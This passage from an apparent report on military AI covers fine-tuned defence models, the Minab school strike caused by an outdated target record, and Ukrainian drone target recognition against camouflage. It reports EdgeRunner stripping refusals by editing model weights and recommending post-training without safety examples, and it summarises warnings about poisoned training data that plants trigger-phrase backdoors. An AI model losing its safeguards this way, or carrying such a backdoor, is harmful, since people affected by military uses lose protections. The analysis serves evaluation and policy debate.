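Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specialised examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in three steps. They first trained it to predict the text of doctrine, then trained it on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defence news, and finally trained it to prefer good answers to flawed ones. They mixed general examples into every step so that it would keep its other abilities.

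Accuracy on SALUTE's multiple-choice questions rose from 72.0% to 86.0%. Training on doctrine text alone raised it to 78.5%, and adding the questions and answers raised it to 85.1%, so the last step added only 0.9 points of accuracy. The average score on general tests fell during training but ended at 64.7, slightly above the initial 64.0.

Part of the gain on SALUTE may come from how the researchers built the test. They kept the source passages for the test questions out of the training data, but they used the same automated process to generate the training and test questions. A model can therefore improve its score by learning the style of the questions as well as the subject. Testing it on questions that soldiers wrote independently would help separate the two effects.

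EdgeRunner reports a similar gain from a larger training set. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5 on four private test sets, at three levels of reasoning effort each. The fine-tuned model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons, significantly worse in two, and tied in the other seven.

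A small test can fail to confirm a large difference between models. On 142 questions about cyber operations, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 at the middle level of effort, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. At the highest level of effort, it made 69% more errors on battlefield medicine, a statistically significant difference. The company publishes only relative error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether its model's error rate was about 3% compared with 2% for GPT-5, or 34% compared with 20%. EdgeRunner's model can run on a laptop without a network connection, which may matter more to a unit in the field than a small difference in accuracy.

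Fine-tuning on military knowledge did not remove the refusals. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, and the model it started from refused 97.0%. A second EdgeRunner model, built on Mistral Small 3.2, refused only 33.8%. The starting model probably explains much of that difference, though the two models' training may also have differed. A military customer who tested only factual knowledge would not have known which model would answer the veterans' questions.

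The company also tried to suppress refusals by editing the weights in EdgeRunner 20B associated with them. One version answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%, and its scores on military tasks fell by an average of 2%. Raising the answer rate to 93% lowered those scores by 14%, with losses of 28% on human resources questions and 4% on cyber operations. FitzGerald and colleagues consider the method a stopgap and recommend new post-training without the safety examples that cause these refusals. They want to keep safety behaviours that do not interfere with a mission, so a customer would still need to specify which requests the model should refuse.

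Retrieval gives a model information missing from its training data without retraining it. In EdgeRunner's product, a user selects documents, and the software finds relevant passages and adds them to the question. The answer includes links to those passages, so an analyst can check it against the source. An agency can use this method for classified reports and recent orders that no commercial developer could have trained on.

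Retrieval helps less when the search does not match a code word or the model cannot process a document's dialect. It may also leave refusals unchanged, because the model receives the same request. The answers are only as current as the agency's records.

Some developers offer government versions of their models. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov for US national security customers in June 2025, it said that these models refused less often when handling classified material and better understood intelligence documents and languages important to national security. Those changes address several of the mismatches described here, but the announcement gave no test scores. An agency would need to compare Claude Gov with the ordinary version on its own documents and languages to find out how much better it performs.

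### Whether training on nearly everything solves the problem

Models trained on much of the public internet may need less specialised training than older systems did. If their training data covers almost every subject, few uses fall completely outside it. SALUTE gives this argument some support. GPT-5 scored 92.2%, while a small model that Park and colleagues adapted to defence scored 86.0%. Size did not always make up for a lack of defence training, though. Qwen3-30B, a larger relative of the adapted model, scored only 78.1% without it.

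SALUTE's questions came from public documents, which GPT-5 may have seen during pretraining. GPT-5's score is therefore good evidence that a general model can answer questions about published doctrine, but much weaker evidence that it could assess a classified report on a new missile. Intelligence work also involves more than answering questions. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to US Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that AI target recognition had "really earned its place" but that automated analysis "doesn't exist today". Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that he still considered AI useful for research and searching data.

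When a question goes beyond what a model has learned, the model may still answer fluently. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a 2025 test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Some invented an answer up to 94% of the time when asked about things that did not exist. Newer models may do better, but an analyst faces the same problem whenever a report mentions an unfamiliar unit or weapon and the model describes it confidently.

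One of EdgeRunner's question sets, built to measure refusals, points to the same weakness. An AI model wrote the 1,047 questions, many of which used made-up terms or left out essential details. One asked about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming a carrier. DeepSeek R1 answered 67.1% of the set and reported a lack of information in only 1.6% of cases. The researchers did not count the unanswerable questions, so these figures do not give an error rate, but they suggest that DeepSeek R1 seldom recognised when it had too little information to answer.

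Secrecy about training data makes such gaps hard to predict. Shaya could measure how far a new radar image was from the nearest training angle, but a buyer of a commercial language model usually cannot find out how much text in a given dialect or which artillery manuals the training data included. High scores on related tasks are somewhat reassuring but cannot show whether that data covered a particular dialect or weapon.

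Training on nearly everything therefore makes good test data more important. The agency has to collect examples of its own work, including rare and difficult cases, measure how the model performs on them, and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the old practice of testing a system once and then deploying it indefinitely is therefore obsolete. They also warn that the Pentagon, which now requires new models to be deployed within 30 days of release, has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

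### The case for separating military and commercial models

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging organisation Signal argue, mainly on security grounds, that armed forces may need to separate their AI from commercial models altogether. They point out that safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of where every component came from and who worked on it. Commercial language models lack such a record for their training data and for the people who labelled examples or rated answers.

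Without traceability, an adversary could place harmful material on websites from which developers collect training data, or manipulate the ratings used in post-training. A model might then behave normally in most tests and fail when a particular phrase appears. More representative test questions would not reliably reveal this, because they would have to include that phrase. Khlaaf and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning and added safeguards may not remove the weakness, since attackers have repeatedly found ways around both.

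Commercial models also learn from personal information about civilians, and attackers can sometimes extract training data by studying a model's answers. Khlaaf and colleagues fear that hostile states could use this information for surveillance and targeting. They want limits on the personal data that developers use and on military use of the resulting models.

They also state that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. As a general claim, this is too strong, or at least hard to test when no one outside the company knows what the data contain. General models have performed well on some military tasks without special training, as in the test of sorting vehicles in Ukrainian war videos. A more defensible claim is that good performance on familiar tasks does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar ones.

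The practical objection to separation is that armed forces have too little text of their own to train a capable general model. The SALUTE collection shrank to about 107 million tokens after filtering, which is enough to adapt a model but far too little to pretrain one. Classified archives would add more text, but not the broad knowledge of language, science and everyday life that a model gets from public text. A military developer could collect that public text itself and keep records of it, at great expense, but would still have to check it for false or malicious material.

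Both EdgeRunner and Park and colleagues adapted an existing model, which is cheaper than training a new one. This gives a customer control over the fine-tuning data but leaves the pretraining data unknown. Park and colleagues, three of whom work for the South Korean arms company Hanwha Systems, therefore know little more than any other user about what Alibaba's model originally learned. They released their model for research and do not intend it for real operations.

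Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data. They recommend investigating whether such models would be more accurate. The evidence so far is mixed. Fine-tuning greatly improved a small model in SALUTE, but GPT-5 still performed better. The gap was smaller in EdgeRunner's results, but its tests are private and the company has an interest in the outcome.

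Others propose keeping the commercial model but limiting what it can affect. Ryan Tseng, a co-founder of the defence company Shield AI, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an aircraft's flight controls and other critical systems should be separate from any language model on board. Johns and colleagues suggest a second program that checks a model's proposals against military rules and refers doubtful cases to a person. Such measures can reduce the harm from a wrong answer whatever its cause, including a poisoned training example. They cannot make the answer correct, and a checking program must also be tested on representative cases.

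Developers and governments also disagree about how far armed forces should rely on these models. Anthropic has argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight after the dispute.

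The Pentagon's refusal was about who decides how the military uses a model, so it does not rebut Anthropic's claim about reliability. The tests described here do not settle that claim either, because none of them put a language model in control of a weapon. Johns and colleagues warn that even a high ARMOR score is not evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use, because their questions leave out deception, disrupted communications and uncertain sensor data. General Claude expected that a person would have to check the software's work "for the foreseeable future" even in the simpler job of proposing options to a commander.

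## The strike on a school in Minab: stored information that was out of date

Human approval, which General Claude expected to remain necessary, did not prevent the deadliest known error of the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and American records still listed it as military. By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. They describe a failure to update stored information, a different fault from the unsuitable training data behind Maven's poor results in Ukraine.

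### The dead and injured

When the war began, the school announced that it was closing, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect their children, according to Airwars (2026). A teacher who survived said that the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and a second hit the building less than a minute later. At least 95 people were injured.

Counts of the dead differ. The New York Times (2026) quoted Iranian officials in March, and Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quoted Iranian state media. The United Nations figures below come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the prosecutor's figures come from Airwars.

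| Who counted | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, quoted in July | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | 123 |

The last two rows are the best supported, because Airwars identified all 157 people by name. The prosecutor's count, which includes a six-month-old fetus, replaced an earlier official total of 168. State media had also reported 168 deaths in total, so the figure of 168 children probably comes from confusing the total with the number of children.

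### How the site had changed

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the base. By 2016, a wall separated it from the base. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The base was still in use less than 100 yards away, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.

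The attack also hit a public health clinic. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the clinic was walled off from the base in about 2024 and opened in 2025. A thorough review of the site in 2020 would therefore have found the school but missed the clinic.

### From the database to the strike

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees MIDB, the military's authoritative database of potential targets. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, so the note never reached the officers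 who chose targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which focused on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

The DIA's entry, which labelled the school building as a military target, then went to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. When such an entry is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Decoder reports that the imagery used for Minab was itself seven years old.

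*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says the base was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. Central Command keeps a list of such targets, which military lawyers examine, and reviewers normally check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. It is not known whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

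Central Command used the Maven Smart System to turn this intelligence into plans. According to the Arms Control Association, Maven's users can generate a list of targets of a chosen type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon inquiry, citing people involved in it. According to EconoTimes's summary of that account, the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day. The software had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

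Early speculation focused on Claude, one component of the Maven Smart System (Defense One, 2026). According to The New York Times, Claude helps intelligence officers find points of interest but does not directly create targets. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* (heise online) concluded that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in selecting the target.

The military's platform for developing targets contained alerts that called for staff to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen reports that senior commanders, rushing to provide targets at the start of the war, bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes for what two sources called "expediency". Analysts could not update everything before the attacks began.

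Target vetting, an optional further check, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. Officers at Central Command used the DIA's outdated data to produce the coordinates for the missiles.

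### The unpublished inquiry

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit. Within a week, Cohen reports, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. One US official said that an independent investigation had replaced it. Other sources told Cohen that the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes.

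A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and reportedly submitted a first version of the findings in April. An official defending the delay said that the failures went back years and needed more examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

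### Whether reliance on AI contributed

Officials told The New York Times in March that the mistake was a human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The best historical evidence for this view is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the embassy as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin". That mistake happened without an AI system, and much of this description would also fit Minab.

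Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made the Minab error, because a closer analysis of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Software could plausibly do this, but the software in use on 28 February did not prevent the strike and, by Bloomberg's account, recommended the site. A tool that can compare images helps only if someone runs it on the right building and acts on the result.

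The opposing view is that AI made it easier to skip the checks. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The pace of the strikes also left less time to question the recommendations. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), or about 460 a day. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

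Staff cuts had also weakened the checks. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made a 90% cut to the teams that help commanders avoid harming civilians. An official told NPR that Central Command had one such staff member left. These teams help draw up lists of places that forces must not strike, including schools. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the attack.

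The two views are compatible. People failed to correct the record, and commanders chose to bypass the warnings. But software that produces a target list in minutes also makes manual verification the slowest remaining step, which makes it tempting to cut. It is unclear whether slower planning would have caught the error. It might not have, since the planners of the Belgrade strike trusted a bad record without any such software.

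The evidence that the record was out of date is also stronger than the evidence of over-reliance on Maven. Several news organisations independently reported the outdated record, and satellite images support their reports. The claim of over-reliance depends mainly on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, some of whom may prefer to blame the software or the people who used it. But these sources were closer to the inquiry than the former officials who spoke in March, before the first version of the inquiry existed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, a standard that applies with or without AI.

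### Why this was not a training-data failure

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the strike as incident 1492 and names Maven and Claude as the systems allegedly involved. The term "AI incident" covers several different faults.

The public record suggests that the failure came from stale input data, in the form of a database entry that still listed the place as military after it had become a school. This kind of change can also cause concept shift, in which the correct answer for the same input changes. But no published account describes a model that had learned the old answer from training examples, or one that misclassified a current image of the school as a barracks. If the inquiry shows that a model independently identified the building as military from images or signals, the failure will have to be reclassified.

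Maven's recognition scores, which Air Force Times cited, are weak evidence about this strike because they measure how well the software recognises objects in images, not how often a target list contains a building whose use has changed.

For the same reason, a test on representative images would not have exposed the fault. Even if Maven's image recognition had correctly classified every recent picture of an Iranian school or naval base, the entry for the school would still have been wrong. To find such a fault, evaluators would have to test the whole process, for example by planting outdated records in an exercise and counting how many get through to approval.

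### Checks that might have caught the error

Old records become less reliable even when they were accurate at first. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of listed sites change their use each year and that none changes back. After t years without an update, the share of wrong entries is

1 − 0.99^t.

That is 1% after one year and 9.6% after ten. A list of 1,000 targets would contain about 10 wrong entries after one year and 96 after ten.

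An age limit would flag every entry whose supporting evidence is older than a set number of years. The age has to be counted from the date of the evidence, because a routine review can make a record look current without checking anything on the ground. The limit also has to be binding. The Minab warnings were a form of age check, and they failed because commanders could dismiss them. A stricter system would keep an old entry off the strike list until someone had confirmed it.

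Confirming targets chosen in advance takes considerable time, but not a prohibitive amount. If one check takes 15 minutes, 1,000 targets take 250 hours, or a working day for about 31 analysts. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Checking would be harder to manage if most of the database were out of date, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data were 10 or 20 years old. If nearly every entry carries a warning, staff will learn to ignore the warnings.

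Recent imagery offers a second check. Software can align two satellite pictures of the same place and mark the differences, such as a new wall or gate, for an analyst to interpret. The older picture should date from when someone last confirmed that the building was military. A picture from 2019 would already have shown the wall around the school, so comparing it with one from 2026 might have revealed little change. An analyst could also have looked for signs of a school in the 2019 picture itself.

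Public information could also have helped. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies. Online listings can be wrong, and an opponent could register a base as a school, so a match should lead to a review rather than automatic removal from the target list. The simplest remedy would have been to connect the analyst's tool to MIDB, since someone had already found the error in 2019.

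### What Central Command has changed

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

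These changes address the fault in the right place, but Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a flag may stop one strike while the wrong entry remains for the next user. The account does not include figures for how many outdated entries the new checks find or how many false warnings they produce. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence will lead to deadly mistakes.

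The new checks also make training data important, which it apparently was not before. A model that helps decide whether a building is civilian has to recognise schools and clinics in southern Iran from above, including those in former barracks. If it was trained mainly on images of American or European schools, it could miss the signs of civilian use and appear to confirm an outdated record.

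## Ukraine: training on data from the front against an opponent who adapts

Ukraine's armed forces train recognition models on video from the same front where they use them. The training data therefore show the fields and Russian vehicles that drones will film, often through the same cameras, which removes many of the mismatches that weakened Maven in Ukraine. But Russian troops disguise their vehicles once drones start to find them, so the operating conditions change partly because the models work.

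### From drone video to trained models

Avengers, a recognition system run by Ukraine's defence ministry, began in 2022 with footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. Volunteers labelled the Russian vehicles in this footage and trained models on it, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers. The models became less useful when Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and their columns no longer drove freely along the roads. Although the footage showed Russian vehicles in the same war, it no longer matched the conditions in which the models were used. The team switched to drone video, in which vehicles appear at many sizes, angles and resolutions.

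Ukraine soon had plenty of data from the front. OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of it by December 2024, its founder told The Japan Times (2024). It was adding about 6 terabytes a day, according to DroneXL (2024). In October 2026 UNITED24 Media, a state outlet, reported that Ukraine's unmanned systems were producing more than 50,000 video streams a month (*What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*).

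People have labelled only a small part of this video. The defence ministry's collection has millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data*. At 30 frames a second, OCHI's 2 million hours of video contain 216 billion frames, so even ten million labelled frames would be about one in 22,000. This comparison is rough, because the two collections may not be the same. Labelling every frame would add little, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but with so few frames labelled, the choice of frames matters at least as much as the size of the archive.

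The Avengers team wrote labelling rules that cover resolution, season and other conditions, and built what it calls a "universal military data set". Developers can filter it for a particular use, so a drone manufacturer, for example, can ask for footage that matches its camera, resolution and flight altitude. CSIS reports that several small models, each trained for one kind of drone or satellite image, analysed footage much more accurately than one large model. Small models also run on cheap chips aboard a drone and take less time to retrain.

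The team tests on a validation set that does not overlap with the training data. It includes tanks in other colours, hidden in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This is a harder and less misleading test than a random split of one collection, though it can include only the disguises the team already knows about.

### Sharing the data with companies and allies

In early 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Palantir launched Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where developers can train and test models on combat data. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have since used it, with a particular focus on stopping Shahed-type attack drones, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

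The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced in January that allies would be able to train their models on Ukrainian data too (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*). The government adopted the necessary resolution in March (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data*). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes a portal that gives allies "direct access" to more than 2 million hours of video. But Militarnyi reports that partners train models without direct access to sensitive databases, and its account is more specific and probably more accurate. OCHI gave the same figure of 2 million hours eighteen months earlier, so the figure is either out of date or refers to a different collection.

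Letting allies train models on data they cannot view protects military secrets, but it makes the data harder to judge. Without browsing the images, an ally cannot easily discover that one type of vehicle appears only in summer, or that labellers confused two similar howitzers. Some footage is also available through the American company Enabled Intelligence, which in June 2026 began offering half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video for training, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026).

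### What footage from the front can and cannot repair

Combat video is a good remedy for ordinary covariate shift. It shows Ukrainian tree lines and ruined villages in every season, and vehicles with the mud, damage and improvised armour they have in use. It also has many cases that are rare in peacetime collections, such as burnt-out tanks and guns half covered by branches.

Data from the front is much weaker on vehicles that nobody noticed. Labellers can mark only what they see, so a well-hidden tank may enter the training set as part of the background, which teaches the model to ignore tanks hidden that way. More footage of the same kind would repeat the mistake. To correct it, labellers would need other evidence, such as later video of the tank driving out from under a camouflage net.

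Decoys cause the opposite error. If a labeller mistakes a dummy howitzer for a real one, the model learns to detect dummies. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, reports that decoys have progressed from inflatables and wooden replicas to moving robotic platforms, with solar-powered heaters in the barrel and smoke launchers that imitate firing. In one Russian video, a strike drone hits a decoy of an American M777 howitzer. The institute thinks decoy recognition cannot yet be fully automated. CSIS credits AI with countering decoys that deceive the human eye, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition.

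Jamming probably leaves another gap in the data, because the footage stops when it cuts a drone's video link. An archive of transmitted video will therefore contain less from the places where jamming is strongest, which tend to be the places the other side most wants to protect.

### Zebra stripes and the race to retrain

In spring 2026 Ukraine began using the Hornet, an American attack drone that can flag possible targets for an operator to choose from. By early June, Russian trucks had appeared with vivid white stripes over their dark green paint. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes push the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model was trained on. Developers could retrain the model on thousands of images of striped trucks, he added, but the Russians could then change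 the pattern. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) shows that a second, swirling design was already in use.

Snow and painted stripes both cause covariate shift, but only the stripes are an opponent's response to the detector. Snow comes back, so images from last winter will help next winter, and testing on them gives a fair idea of the score to expect. When an opponent adapts, last month's test score is likely to overstate current performance, and images of an abandoned paint scheme may never be useful again.

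How much this costs depends on which side changes faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 80% of trucks in a familiar pattern and 30% in a new one. If the opponent repaints every truck at once every C weeks, and retraining takes R weeks, the detector's average over a full cycle is

(R × 30% + (C − R) × 80%) / C.

If an army changes the pattern on its trucks every eight weeks, a team that retrains in two weeks finds 67.5% of the trucks on average, and a team that needs six weeks finds 42.5%. In practice an army repaints its trucks gradually, which softens the initial drop but also gives the developers few examples of the new pattern at first.

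Few figures on retraining times are public. The clearest is for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles. CSIS reports that Zvook needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and that its developers then update every station remotely. Collection may be this fast because the microphones record drones that fly over the network. For images, CSIS says only that Ukrainian engineers retrain their models frequently. A spokesperson for Brave1, the government's defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was "continuously adapting" to Russian camouflage but would not give specifics.

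It is also unclear how well the stripes work. The commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as" (UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*). He has reason to discourage the tactic, but Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that a Russian military channel also doubted it would affect current software. Newdick notes that the paint may not affect infrared cameras and makes a truck more conspicuous to anyone watching the video. Developers could also train a drone to look for stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them. If the paint helps, it probably does so during the search, when software scans a road and decides what to show the operator. It would matter less once the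 operator has chosen the truck as a target.

Training a model to ignore paint and rely only on a truck's shape might be a more lasting solution to painted stripes, but the model would be more likely to flag civilian trucks as military. Green paint and the "Z" symbol help distinguish Russian army trucks from civilian ones, and both kinds of truck use the roads where the Hornets search for targets. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses.

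Russia used a similar trick in 2023, when it began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers. US Central Command's chief technology officer later confirmed that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. An opponent can refine such tricks much faster with a copy of the model to test them on. After a Russian drone that had chosen its own target killed three people, Ukrainian investigators found its object-recognition software in the wreckage, unencrypted and readable (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). If the trained model survives along with the code, engineers can test whether paint or netting fools it. Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones, mainly to stop Russia from copying it, but this should also make such tests harder.

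### Results, and who reports them

Most of the published figures come from people with a reason to promote the technology, and they measure different things.

| System | Reported result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers | Identifies about 70% of enemy equipment in video, at 2.2 seconds per object | Defence ministry, 2025 |
| Zvook | 1.6% false positives | CSIS case study |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% of strikes succeed, up from 10–20% | CSIS interviews with officers and manufacturers |
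| TFL-1 guidance module | Strikes 2 to 4 times as effective | Chief executive of its maker, The Fourth Law, 2025 |
| TFL-1 guidance module | First 10 test launches all hit | Test data reported by Le Monde |

The Avengers figure is the only one in the table that measures recognition of vehicles in video. It depends on how the ministry counted the equipment. If analysts first marked every vehicle they could see, a tank hidden from both the analysts and the software would not count as a miss, and the share of all vehicles that Avengers finds would be below 70%. The figure also leaves out false alarms. The ministry wants foreign partners for its data and software, which gives it a reason to publish its better results.

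The strike figures are larger but are weak evidence of how well the software recognises targets. In terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target on the screen and flips a switch, and the software then follows that object and steers the drone into it. The software does not need to identify the object, so new paint should make little difference as long as the pilot recognises the truck. It will follow a decoy just as well. The main purpose of terminal guidance is to defeat jamming. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect the area within about 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, while TFL-1 steers a drone over its last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine. The drone can therefore lock on before it enters the jammed area.

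That makes a large improvement plausible. CSIS reports that crews who once needed eight or nine drones per target now often need one or two, which fits the change in success rates. However, the size of the gain depends on the pilot. Highly skilled pilots already hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, so reaching 70–80% would improve their results by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.5. A "success" may also mean any hit on a tank, including one that leaves it repairable.

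Litnarovych reports that The Fourth Law claims a two- to fourfold gain, which is in line with the CSIS figures, but the company sells the module. Ten hits in ten launches is encouraging but proves little, since a system that hits 75% of the time would achieve this in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. The website Defence Matters notes that nobody outside the companies has verified the results, and that the companies have not published a false-lock rate. In one such error, in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025).

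The institute also found that both sides ran into difficulties with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries no radio signal to jam, so a person can see and steer all the way to the target, and recognition is left to that person instead of software. Fibre-optic models have risen from about a fifth of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones to 70% (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*).

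This is less practical for a drone that flies 200 kilometres, and AI has spread quickly among drones with that range. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. By comparison, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it produced about 2 million drones of all kinds. The armed forces evidently find the Hornets worth using, but the number used doesn't measure how often the software flags the right truck.

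### Whether the data would suit another war

Foreign armies and companies have sought Ukraine's data because they have nothing comparable. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that no laboratory, simulation or peacetime exercise can replicate this data. The argument is most convincing for a NATO country that expects to face Russia, since it would encounter many of the same vehicles, decoys and jammers. Some of what a model learns should also be useful elsewhere, such as how to pick out a partly hidden vehicle in shaky, low-resolution video. Training images from one place can help a model work in another, as the VisDrone images from China did with European aerial footage.

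A model is likely to do worse on scenes very different from its training data, as Shaya's radar networks did. A war in the Pacific would involve ships, aircraft and Chinese vehicles, seen against water, jungle and ports. Millions of frames of Russian armour on farmland include few useful examples of any of these. The Arctic is a closer match, because the opponent might well be Russia and Ukrainian footage includes snow. But the Arctic has months of darkness and large areas without trees or roads, and extreme cold changes how vehicles look in infrared.

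Equipment designed for one war has already failed in another. Skydio, an American manufacturer, built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan where jamming was rare or absent. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the drone's communications and reduced its range. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that could resist jamming. The fault lay in the radio, not in a trained model, but the requirements reflected the previous war much as old training data would.

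Developers could test whether Ukrainian footage helps in other theatres with fairly few resources, by training one model with the footage and another without it, then comparing the two on images of Pacific or Arctic exercises. No such comparison appears to be public. Until someone runs one, the most reasonable way to use the Ukrainian data in another theatre is to train an initial model on it and then retrain that model on local images.

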